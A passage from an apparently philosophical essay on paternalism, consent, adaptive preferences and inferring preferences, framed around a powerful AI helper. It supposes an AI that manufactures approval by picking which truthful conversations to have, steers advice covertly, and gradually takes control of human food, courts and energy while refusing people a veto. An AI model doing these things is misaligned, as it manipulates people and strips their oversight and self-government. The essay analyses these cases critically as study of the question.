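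Another approach is to act only where many idealizations agree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves, however much they differ about other things, would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. But the helper still chooses which procedures to consult and how much agreement to require. If a simple majority is enough, the helper can get the result it wants by adding procedures that support that result. For example, if three of five procedures support Mara keeping her grief, adding two that support losing it creates a four-to-three majority for losing it. If the helper needs unanimity to act, adding procedures can only prevent action. This is much safer, but a single eccentric procedure can then block anything, so the helper will want to exclude eccentric procedures and must judge which ones are eccentric. Doing nothing can also be harmful, as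 it would be for the man with the treatable infection.

Letting the person choose the idealization procedure or reject its result leaves the least to the helper's judgment. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motivations from their behavior, suggests something similar on a small scale, with users editing the AI's proposals or giving it an initial idea to refine. It also warns that AI outputs often have an authoritative tone that masks subjective judgments. Even when the person chooses, the helper still decides which options to offer, how to describe them, and whether the person is in a fit state to choose.

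The helper also decides what to do after Mara refuses a proposal. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of accepting each proposal, independently of her other answers. If the helper makes ten proposals, the chance that she accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A veto that she has to keep repeating is therefore weak protection, and she is much better protected if a refusal ends the matter until she raises it again. Even then, she can only veto what she understands. She could reject the advice of a Mara who had learned more about grief, but she would have little basis for judging a galaxy-sized Mara.

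### Serving a person's true self

Ben-Moshe (2023) argues in *Internal and External Paternalism* that a helper can be paternalistic even if he says he is only doing what the person truly wants. He defines paternalism as limiting someone's liberty or interfering with her decisions for her own good, against her will or contrary to her values and preferences. The definition is based on her current judgment, so it can apply even if a truer or wiser self would agree with the helper.

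He discusses Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three who is paralyzed from the neck down after a fall from a horse. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, Mr. R. tells his wife he wants his ventilator disconnected. Two years before the accident, he had told her he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted Mr. R.'s identity and wants to refuse his request for the sake of the values Mr. R. has long lived by.

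Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the standard comes from Mr. R.'s own values. He contrasts it with the case of a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken. He thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to recognize the standard by deliberating from where he is now. If it would take a blow to the head or a nonrational conversion to convince him, the case for interfering is much weaker. Telling Fred where the diamond is would easily pass this test, and following galaxy Joe would fail it.

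The helper also should not interfere in ways that damage the person's ability to deliberate, and at some point it has to stop interfering. Ben-Moshe says that if Mr. R. has talked through his situation over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. Continuing to insist otherwise may be a mistake or "mere bluff".

These conditions are useful because they make claims about a person's true self answerable to the person. But Ben-Moshe's view that internal paternalism interferes less substantially is harder to accept. Mr. R. stays on the ventilator whether the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s values or to society's. Appealing to Mr. R.'s own values may give the intern a better justification, but it doesn't make Mr. R. any freer. The intern may also have to choose between Mr. R.'s true and ideal selves. Ben-Moshe says that evidence about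 a true self usually comes from the past, while evidence about an ideal self concerns what the person might come to think in the future, and the two may conflict.

### Measuring how deferential a helper is

All deferential care involves some judgment by the helper, since even a waiter has to interpret an order. But some helpers leave much more to the person than others. One measure is how much the help changes when the person's attitudes change and the helper's opinions stay the same. This isn't enough, because a benefactor who only wants Jim to be happy will also adjust to Jim's tastes. A more revealing test holds the person fixed and changes the helper's opinions, including its opinion about how to idealize people. The helper would bring Lonnie clear fluids under any reasonable opinion about idealization, so its judgment makes no difference to what he gets. But if Mara would keep her grief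 under one such opinion and lose it under another, what happens to her depends on the helper's judgment.

Researchers already measure something like this in language models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), researchers planted a verdict about a moral case in the assistant's earlier reply, then had the user call the conduct either acceptable or wrong. They measured deference by how far the user's change of side moved the assistant's next verdict while the planted verdict stayed the same. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also compares a model's answer with the one it would have given had the user's perspective been different. On its scale, one half means the user's perspective made no difference, and a higher score indicates deference. It found that models could be about equally independent in substance but differ a good deal in how they expressed their judgments,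 so a polite or receptive manner is a poor guide to how much a helper defers.

Both studies are about judgments of right and wrong, where deference can be a fault, but a person asking for help with her own life may be entitled to deference. Researchers could adapt the method by giving a model different opinions and checking whether its advice to the same person changes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) is about language models covertly steering advice toward their own opinions.

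People's approval of the help is a less reliable measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of the AI assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged for a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The researchers say this could reflect a weakness in relying on short-term preferences, or a lasting human desire to defer.

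When people really want to defer, doing what they ask can conflict with leaving decisions to them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants hand important decisions back to users. In each test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. Models in early trials consistently declined, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The benchmark gives credit for declining, on the assumption that people should not rely on today's models for consequential decisions in a brief exchange. That may be good policy, but it is the researchers' judgment, not the user's. If Mara said she was too tired to choose and asked the helper to decide about her grief, handing the question back would protect her agency but refuse her request.

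## Consent given beforehand, afterwards or only hypothetically

A helper that can't work out which of Mara's wants should prevail can still ask whether she agrees to a particular act. Surgeons routinely do this without a theory of what their patients really want. Asking helps less when someone is unconscious, refuses something that looks obviously good for her, or requests something she may regret. In such cases, philosophers have looked for consent in what the person said before the act (*prior consent*), says after it (*subsequent consent*), or would say if asked under stated conditions (*hypothetical consent*).

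### What a person would have agreed to

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defends some laws that restrict people's liberty for their own good. Because people know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, Dworkin thought it prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own mistakes. He considered a restriction acceptable if fully rational people would agree to it as protection. He expected them to accept limits mainly on decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, or made under great pressure. For example, they would reject an absolute ban on suicide but might accept an enforced waiting period, because fear and depression can pass. He also wanted anyone who interferes to bear a heavy burden of proof and use the least restrictive method, even at great expense. This reasoning might justify making Mara wait before a helper removed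 her grief, but not refusing her forever.

A lot depends on what "fully rational" means. Dworkin describes a man who knows the statistics on car accidents and still thinks that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin is inclined to call this irrational, and expects that we would find inconsistencies in the man's calculations if we looked closely. He may be right, but the rational man who accepts the seat belt law might simply have different priorities. Dworkin himself warned that a dispute over what rational people would accept may be "a disguised version of evaluative and normative disagreement".

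Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, so it binds nobody. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares relying on hypothetical agreement to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. He also considers the objection that hypothetical consent is redundant. An unconscious patient who needs blood would presumably agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, but then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whichever reason she would have had, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

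Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a woman whose Christian Science faith forbids it, and the other is a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling. Her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, while his comes from a fear he may want to be rid of.

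Enoch explains the difference by separating two concerns within autonomy, *nonalienation* (living by one's own deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (having the last say). If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, even when he insists, she violates his sovereignty, though no deep commitment of his is at stake. What he would have decided under other conditions doesn't change that, so hypothetical consent can address concerns about nonalienation but not about sovereignty. Mara is awake and the mind in question is hers, so a helper can't replace her answer with one it has imagined.

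Even when nobody can answer, someone has to choose the conditions under which to imagine the question. The frightened man would refuse if he were simply awake, so to get his agreement the doctor has to imagine him unafraid as well. Enoch accepts this and says the conditions should filter out desires from which a person is alienated. But the doctor must then decide which desires those are, which turns a question about consent into one about which wants the patient endorses. If the doctor also imagines the patient knowing more or reasoning better, the answer depends on a fuller idealization, which requires further choices.

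Enoch is also unsure which should count for more when a person's commitments conflict with the answer they would likely give. He imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is devout but would have given in and accepted a blood transfusion if awake.

### What a person agreed to beforehand

Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asked them to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Gerald Dworkin thinks the crew may hold him to this, since he gave the order to guard against that change of mind. Unlike hypothetical consent, the order was an actual decision about both the restraint and the conditions for it, so the crew needn't ask what an ideal Odysseus would want.

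Few cases are as simple as that of Odysseus. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, describes a woman on a diet who asks a friend to stop her from gorging herself at a feast. At the feast she reconsiders and concludes that the diet never suited her character. Phipps-Morgan argues that the friend should respect this new decision, provided she has reflected and isn't just giving in to temptation. The friend therefore has to judge which of these has happened, a judgment Odysseus's crew didn't have to make.

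The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested instead following whichever decision the person made most voluntarily. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tests such proposals by imagining a creature that is muddled all its life except for five lucid minutes. It usually enjoys wearing a red hat, but during those minutes it decides the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no firm view about what to do. The example casts doubt on the view that a wiser self should automatically govern an ordinary one.

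Advance directives, in which people give instructions about their future medical care, raise a serious version of the problem. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a visiting medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still well, had refused life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will otherwise kill her. He concluded that her doctors should honor the refusal and let her die, according to Cowley (2018) in *Dementia, identity and the role of friends*. He thought that people have an interest in the shape of their whole lives as well as in how each day feels, and that Margo had been able to judge the shape of her life when she wrote her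 instructions.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagrees. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues for limits on such directives because people decide poorly in advance and society has duties to protect people with disabilities. In her slides *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people are bad at predicting their quality of life with dementia, and that following a directive may discriminate against the later self.

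Some philosophers would say that the later Margo is a different person, in which case the directive would be one person's order to let another die. Ronald Dworkin holds in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that personal identity survives dementia. Even if he is right, Margo's earlier decision doesn't automatically outrank her present contentment, since people often change their minds without becoming someone else.

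Odysseus's order seems to have more authority than Margo's. He knew what the song did to people, and he would soon recover and be able to say whether the crew had done the right thing. The earlier Margo was deciding irrevocably about a life she had never experienced. John Stuart Mill, who usually opposed paternalism, thought people's judgment of their own interests deserved less trust in such cases. Still, giving Margo the antibiotics would be morally bad in one way, because it would override her considered decision about her own life.

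The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a more general form of this difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Someone who agrees to such a change can't fully know what she is agreeing to, however honestly others describe it. Having her grief removed may be such an experience for Mara. A helper could tell her how other people fared, but she would still be agreeing to become someone whose outlook she can't yet share.

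### What a person says afterwards

Asking afterwards seems to solve this problem, because the person then knows what happened. Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) developed this idea into a general theory based on actual consent, in which people can give up their right against interference by agreeing either beforehand or afterwards. In a passage quoted in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979), Carter counts someone as consenting afterwards if she says she consents, or if she is disposed to say so when asked or once she learns some relevant fact.

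Chwang defends subsequent consent but distinguishes it from gratitude. In a case he takes from Van De Veer, hoodlums knock a man out, which keeps him from boarding a plane that later explodes. The man may be delighted to have missed the flight and still demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting means not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up any complaint about it. So people's gladness about what a helper did would not show that they consented to it.

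Critics also object that the person might die before she can consent, so luck would determine whether the helper acted rightly. Chwang answers that luck can upset prior consent too, since a surgeon might receive a forged form, and that in both cases we can judge people by what they reasonably expected. This standard is fair to a passerby who pulls a stranger off an unsafe bridge. But a helper that can implant approval can be nearly certain of getting it. Unless something rules out manufactured approval, the helpers with the most power to manipulate people would have the best excuse for interfering with them.

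As Phipps-Morgan reports, Carter required that the interference not cause the later consent, so the helper may not brainwash the person, distort her desires or withhold relevant information. Taken literally, this excludes too much, since the woman on the bridge may be alive to approve only because someone grabbed her. Chwang would look at how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas the woman on the bridge can judge her rescue for herself. But he admits that his line between good and bad causes is "nebulous". Upbringing is hard to separate from manipulation, especially since a young child has no earlier opinion for parents to override.

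A more definite fix is to count later approval only if it rests on values the person would have developed without the interference. *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* (Davies, 2017) discusses a young person who would accept a wretched old age in return for small pleasures now. Davies thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop her, because her values will predictably change. If being forced to save doesn't cause that change, her approval at 70 is some evidence in favor of having forced her. But this test discounts the thanks of a patient who refused treatment because of his depression and recovered when treated against his will, even though he may have good reason to be thankful. The test also requires knowing what the person would have valued without the interference, and there may be no such baseline for people who have dealt with the same powerful AI every day since childhood.

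Prediction makes the problem worse even if the helper never lies or edits anyone's mind. If it can foresee how Mara would respond to each of a thousand truthful conversations about grief, and 20 of them would leave her approving of whatever it did, it can pick one of the 20. She hears only true things and thinks them over for herself, so her approval passes Chwang's test, but the helper knew what she would conclude before she began. Requiring it to tell her everything relevant helps a little, but it would still choose the order and emphasis.

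Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people facing transformative choices should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together. He was writing about how people should choose for themselves, and a helper that borrowed the method could abuse it. Take the climber whom a helper could make love watching paint dry. Let leaving her alone count as 0, and suppose she rates the change at −10 now but would rate it at +10 afterwards. If her present self has a weight of 0.6 and her later self 0.4, the total is

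0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2,

so the helper should leave her alone. But if it can make her later self twice as enthusiastic, the total becomes −6 + 8 = +2. Unless the later self has no weight at all, enough enthusiasm will always tip the balance.

Later objections are harder to dismiss than later approval, because a helper that wants approval has no reason to manufacture objections. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that if the person on the bridge condemns the rescue afterwards, that doesn't make the original rescue wrong, but it does make any further interference wrong. This suggests that a powerful helper should treat approval as weak evidence and an objection as a reason to stop. The rule doesn't protect people from a change that removes their wish to object.

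### Mara and the three tests

Mara has asked the helper to remove her grief, so it has her prior consent, but not her informed consent. Whether it has her hypothetical consent depends on the conditions someone imagines, as do her idealized wants. If she only lacks facts, the helper can tell her the facts and ask again instead of imagining her answer.

Consent given afterwards doesn't help to choose between the options, because either one could lead Mara to approve of it. If the helper removes her grief, she will be content and have no complaint. If it makes her wait a year and the grief eases, she may well be glad that it waited.

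If the removal were reversible, Mara and the helper could make an arrangement like Odysseus's. Mara could agree to a month without grief, on condition that the helper restores it before asking her whether to remove it again. When she answered, she would remember the relief without being under its influence. The memory might still sway her, and a month would not show her what decades without grief are like, but her approval would no longer come from the altered state.

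Requiring all three kinds of consent for a permanent change would prevent several abuses. The helper could not overrule Mara's refusal by claiming that she would agree under other conditions, or change her first and rely on her thanks. Nor could it hold her to an old request that she would predictably come to resent. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies, since an unconscious patient may never have said anything about transfusions. It also couldn't settle Margo's case, where withholding the antibiotics goes against her present contentment and giving them goes against her earlier decision.

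Other failures would remain. Someone must choose the conditions for hypothetical consent, and a helper could influence Mara before she agrees or ask her on an evening when she is exhausted. The tests also apply only to proposals that someone makes to her. Mara could give all three kinds of consent to losing her grief and still be asking for it only because her employer gave her no time to mourn.

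## Wants formed under powerlessness

Mara wants to lose her grief partly because her employer gave her no time to mourn, and she may still wish she had that time. Other people stop wishing for what they can't have, and then a helper may find nothing to put right, even after a careful interview. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called wants shaped this way *adaptive preferences* and illustrated them with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and no longer wants them.

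In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster uses the fable of the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from it, because it thinks they are sour. But it thinks so only because it is sure it will never get them, so its opinion can hardly justify keeping them out of reach. In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything a helper did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy their wants would give the helper no guidance.

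### Ways of learning to want less

Someone who follows a Stoic or Buddhist discipline also learns to want less, but she has decided to change. Elster calls this *character planning* and thinks it can be good for a person's autonomy. The fox's wants changed without its deciding anything, or "behind its back", as Elster might put it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences differ from deliberate character planning, but thinks Elster doesn't explain the difference clearly. It can't just be that the fox's desires changed unconsciously, because people also get hungry without deciding to, and that doesn't make their desire for dinner suspect. It also isn't enough that planners bring their desires into line with their second-order desires. Colburn borrows an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife doesn't want to wash the dishes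 but wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. She may have come to want obedience because her society offered so little to independent-minded women.

Colburn's own test is whether a want results from *covert influence*, meaning that the explanation for the want would stop being correct if the person knew it. If a cinema flashes ice cream advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice, the audience may want ice cream and think they simply like it. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

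This test detects self-deception well, but it misses many people who live under someone else's power. A woman might say that she stopped wanting a vote because she would never get one and the wish was making her miserable. She knows why she changed, so she passes the test, but she might still be better off with a vote.

Other adjustments are sensible. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, notes that children who want to fly like birds soon drop the idea and are probably better off for it. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Elster suggests measuring people's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do, which would make giving up such dreams look like a loss of autonomy. Nussbaum thinks he needs a theory of justice to explain why it is worse for a serf to stop wanting political equality than for a short man to stop wanting to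 be a basketball star. Both may have lost the want in much the same way, but people have a right to political equality.

### Contentment as evidence

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 percent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Yet Indian widows tended to have especially poor health and nutrition. The figures don't show how ill any particular widow was, and some of the widowers may have complained more because they missed having someone to look after them. Still, a health service that assigned doctors based on these complaints would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

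Nussbaum also describes women she met in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government program reached their village, they apparently felt no anger about this. Afterward, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay and did not think it wrong. Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage, hated the abuse but thought women had to put up with it. A helper who asked both women what was wrong in their lives could have learned about the violence from Vasanti, but Jayamma might not have mentioned her wages.

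Nussbaum's remedy is to judge a society by what its people are able to do and be, whether or not they complain. Her *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* lists ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment, including a say in politics. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would give no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of these, but would count an equally habitual preference for having it.

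The entry on emotions in Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being able to grieve for people we love. Nussbaum wants societies to secure capabilities without making anyone use them, so Mara could choose not to dwell on her brother's death. But a helper that permanently removed her grief might also remove her ability to grieve for him, and then she could not change her mind.

### An outside standard

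Nussbaum openly judges people by a standard that does not come from their own wants, and she argues that her rivals do the same less openly. Brandt called his cognitive psychotherapy value-free, yet expected it to weaken an "exaggerated" desire for money in a man who grew up poor. No fact about the man shows how much he ought to care about money. Nussbaum is therefore right that rivals like Brandt rely on an outside standard, but it does not follow that her own is correct.

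Nussbaum tries to keep her list of central capabilities from becoming oppressive. The Amish, for example, can support everyone's right to vote while believing it would be wrong to vote themselves. Listening to women in India persuaded her to give property rights a more prominent place on the list. People who have gained literacy or protection from violence don't want to go back, which she also takes as evidence for the list.

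But participants in Nussbaum's project do not always agree. Those from Scandinavia thought no life could be fully human without a relationship to nature, while some from South Asia considered this a romantic indulgence when people were suffering. Nussbaum kept it on her list of central capabilities but admitted there was no consensus. Sen has refused to endorse any such list because he thinks people should settle the matter through democratic deliberation. This would leave outsiders less to decide, but people who have learned to expect little may also ask for little when they deliberate.

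### Questioning a want without dismissing the person

Serene Khader tries to keep the criticism of such wants without treating the people who have them as defective. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that made flourishing difficult, and if the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The person need not be irrational or lack autonomy. Khader wants outsiders to start with only a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people they hope to help.

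She also warns outsiders against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, or assuming that a choice between bad options shows what someone really wants. If Mara would rather lose her grief than go to work while grieving, a helper still doesn't know what she would choose if she could grieve at home. People may also be making trade-offs that others have forced on them. A woman who risks HIV because she fears angering her husband may be protecting her income and her physical safety.

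The reviewer objects that Khader moves too quickly from the harm of telling people to abandon their cultures to the conclusion that their preferences are autonomous. The reviewer also asks why a preference should count as adaptive if the person is only choosing sensibly under bad conditions. In such cases, Khader herself recommends changing the conditions and leaving the preferences alone. This is good advice for a helper that can alter minds, but the helper still needs some idea of basic flourishing to know which conditions are bad.

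Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many wants dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether people endorse these wants on reflection, though he admits that not every kind of reflection counts and that requiring full information would demand too much. If a farmer has come to love a valley he could never afford to leave, a helper can take that love seriously under this test. But the farmer's reflection may have adapted along with his wants, so his endorsement does not show that he would have chosen the valley if he had been free to leave.

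Disabled people have particular reason to distrust the label, because others often use it to discount what they say about their own lives. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, writes that pervasive mistrust of already underrepresented groups is a serious epistemic injustice, one that wrongs them as sources of knowledge. Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, discuss how regularly people disregard disabled people's testimony. If a disabled woman says she is content, a doubter can treat her contentment as proof of how far she has adapted, so that nothing she says can count in her favor. Follow-up studies can measure how people adapt to disability, but they can't justify dismissing her without learning about her life.

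Khader makes a related complaint in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* She quotes claims that girls in Vietnam and sub-Saharan Africa have trouble completing school because they can't make decisions or imagine a different future, and says such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South. An aid worker who believed these claims might try to change the girls' attitudes when the girls actually needed money for school fees.

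Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether a person's life is good with what others owe them. A disabled woman who says her life is good may be right, and her contentment is evidence that she is, but her city may still owe her a ramp into the library. A helper can therefore believe her and still offer the ramp.

### People who want only what an AI allows

Suppose an AI that cares slightly about humans has controlled their food, energy and courts for three generations. People might have handed over control gradually rather than lost it in a violent takeover. The AI lets them choose their work, homes and festivals, but blocks any choice that would interfere with its plans. At the start, people want 100 things and the AI allows 60, so it satisfies 60 percent of their wants. Their grandchildren want only those 60 things, so it satisfies 100 percent without allowing anything more.

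If the AI serves the grandchildren's wants, it confirms their loss of power, though it can justify doing so by citing their own answers. If it overrides those wants because it thinks humans ought to govern themselves, it replaces their view of human good with its own. It would also be using power they never gave it to tell them they should want more power. Extrapolating their volition may not help much, because Yudkowsky's procedure starts from the people they wish they were, and they may only wish to be better at organizing festivals.

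The women in Andhra Pradesh learned to expect more from a program that came from outside their village. If one AI controls everything, there may be nothing outside its control that could raise people's expectations in this way. Nussbaum considers the worry that any regime could justify itself by the desires it produces. She replies that people in every culture go on wanting food, health, security, mobility and the use of reason, and that regimes that fail to provide such things are unstable. But an AI could reliably provide food, health and security while keeping every important decision for itself. It might also be strong enough to stay in power even if people became restless.

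Two recent papers on AI alignment come close to this problem. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, treats alignment as a problem of controlling how people's preferences develop, not just satisfying the ones they have. An AI designed this way could notice that people's wants had shrunk from 100 to 60, but someone would still have to decide whether that was bad and which way to steer them. *Positive Alignment* suggests that AI could encourage careful deliberation and help groups work through their own conflicts of value. This leaves more of the decision to people, as long as the AI does not control what they can deliberate about.

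*Position* (2026) argues against aligning AI with aggregated human preferences and proposes a floor of standards, such as being accurate rather than flattering. It describes this floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That may be true of people today, but people who had grown up under an AI's rule might aspire to a more honest ruler without ever wondering whether they needed a ruler at all.

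### Finding out what people would want with more power

The AI could compare wants formed under different conditions by letting some communities govern themselves for a generation and seeing whether they would return to the old arrangement. Elster thought that changes due to learning were usually hard to reverse, whereas adaptation could be undone, as when someone used to city life moves to the country and gets used to that. If people who tried self-government wanted to keep it, and people elsewhere wanted it once they had tried it, the AI would have good evidence that the grandchildren's contentment came from a lack of options. If each group preferred whatever it was used to, the comparison would be inconclusive. Even a change that is hard to reverse isn't always due to learning, since addiction is hard to reverse too.

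The AI could also restore people's options before asking what they want. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, Elster says that if someone wants to do a thing and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the want. The AI could therefore give people control of their courts and water supply, without requiring anyone to become a judge or attend a meeting. Once people were used to having that control, the AI could ask whether they wanted to keep it.

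Because freedoms conflict, the AI would still need a view about which options matter, though not a full account of how humans should live. In Nussbaum's example, a business's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. The way the AI asks also matters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites studies in which people valued the same item more when they already had it than when they could buy it. People might therefore decline control of the courts if the AI offered it, but refuse to give it up if they already had it.

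The restored options must also include some that people could use against the AI's plans. Otherwise the AI has only added to the list of things it allows. An AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to kindness might use that share to feed everyone and still refuse to give them a veto.

The AI could also treat its own influence as a reason to doubt people's approval. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its rule is good for them. If 95 percent of people would be content under a good ruler and 20 percent under a bad one, hearing that one randomly chosen person is content raises the probability that its rule is good to

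0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83 percent.

But if people have adapted so thoroughly that 90 percent would be content even under a bad ruler, the probability rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent.

A complaint would still give the AI some evidence that its rule is bad. If only 5 percent of people would complain under a good ruler and 10 percent under a bad one, one complaint raises the probability that its rule is bad from 50 percent to about 67 percent. But the AI would have to estimate these rates itself, and it would have an interest in underestimating how far people had adapted.

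An AI could also use doubt about people's contentment as an excuse to take over. If it decided that their contentment meant nothing and chose their future for them, it would be treating them much as doubters treat the disabled woman. Its doubt is a good reason to offer them more power and keep listening for complaints, but not to tell them they are unhappy or make them govern themselves.

Some people might try self-government for years and still prefer to leave it to the AI. Nussbaum describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed forcing all Pakistani women to wear it. People who were tired of running the courts could likewise give up their own part without giving up anyone else's right to take part. The AI would then have to keep offering self-government to them and to their children, who had no say in their parents' choice.

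## Mathematical results on inferring and changing preferences

Even if an AI gave people every option and recorded everything they did, it would still have to infer what they wanted. Ng and Russell showed that many sets of preferences fit the same behavior, assuming that people choose well. But people often choose badly, so the AI has to infer from the same record both what a person wants and how well they pursue it.

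Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a record of a person's behavior is not enough to separate their preferences from their irrationality. They describe a person by a *reward function*, *R*, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's *policy*, which specifies what they do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the AI knows π completely, so it can already predict everything the person will do.

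### One record, four accounts

Take the man who says he wants to spend his evenings with his children but spends them on his phone. Suppose that he is on his phone every weekday evening and plays with his children every Saturday. At least four accounts fit this record:

| Account | Weekday scores | Saturday scores | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | phone 1, children 0 | phone 0, children 1 | Takes the higher score |
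| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | phone −1, children 0 | phone 0, children −1 | Takes the lower score |
| No preferences | phone 0, children 0 | phone 0, children 0 | Follows his routine whatever the scores |
| Weak-willed | phone 0, children 1 | phone 0, children 1 | Takes the higher score on Saturdays and the lower one after work |

All four accounts make the same predictions, so watching him for longer would not show which is true. But the right way to help him depends on the answer. If he is rational, the helper should leave his evenings alone. If he is weak-willed, it might lock his phone on weekdays. If he is anti-rational, it should do that and also keep him away from his children on Saturdays. If he has no preferences, nothing it does matters to him.

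The general proof is that for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior. So a record of someone's behavior alone doesn't rule out any set of preferences.

Asking the man doesn't solve this problem, because his answer is also an action. An anti-rational man with the opposite preferences would give the same answer, so the helper has to assume that the man means what he says.

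This ignorance could lead to a large loss. Suppose one choice of evening is worth 1 to him and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, he loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the largest possible loss.

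### Why the simplest account doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity, *K*, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that specifies a planner and a reward function can also produce the person's behavior, if someone adds a short instruction to apply one to the other. So *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*, where *a* is the length of that instruction. A program for the behavior can in turn produce the no-preferences account, if someone adds an instruction to behave this way regardless and score everything at zero. If that takes length *b*, then

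*K*(no preferences) ≤ *K*(π) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

This is true of every pair of planner and reward function that fits, including the correct one, so no pair can be much simpler than the one with no preferences. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

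Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the account most of us would believe is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. The results they do prove depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the believable account is a single character long. They therefore assume a language in which the extra instructions are short.

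A critic could object that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it has worked well even though physicists could also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. Perhaps the shortest program for the man's behavior works by way of his real wants. The conjecture would then be false, but the believable account would still be only about as simple as the absurd ones. Physicists can often accept such a tie, because rival accounts that make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. A helper needs to break the tie, because what it should do for the man depends on which account is right.

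### What an assumption adds, and whose it is

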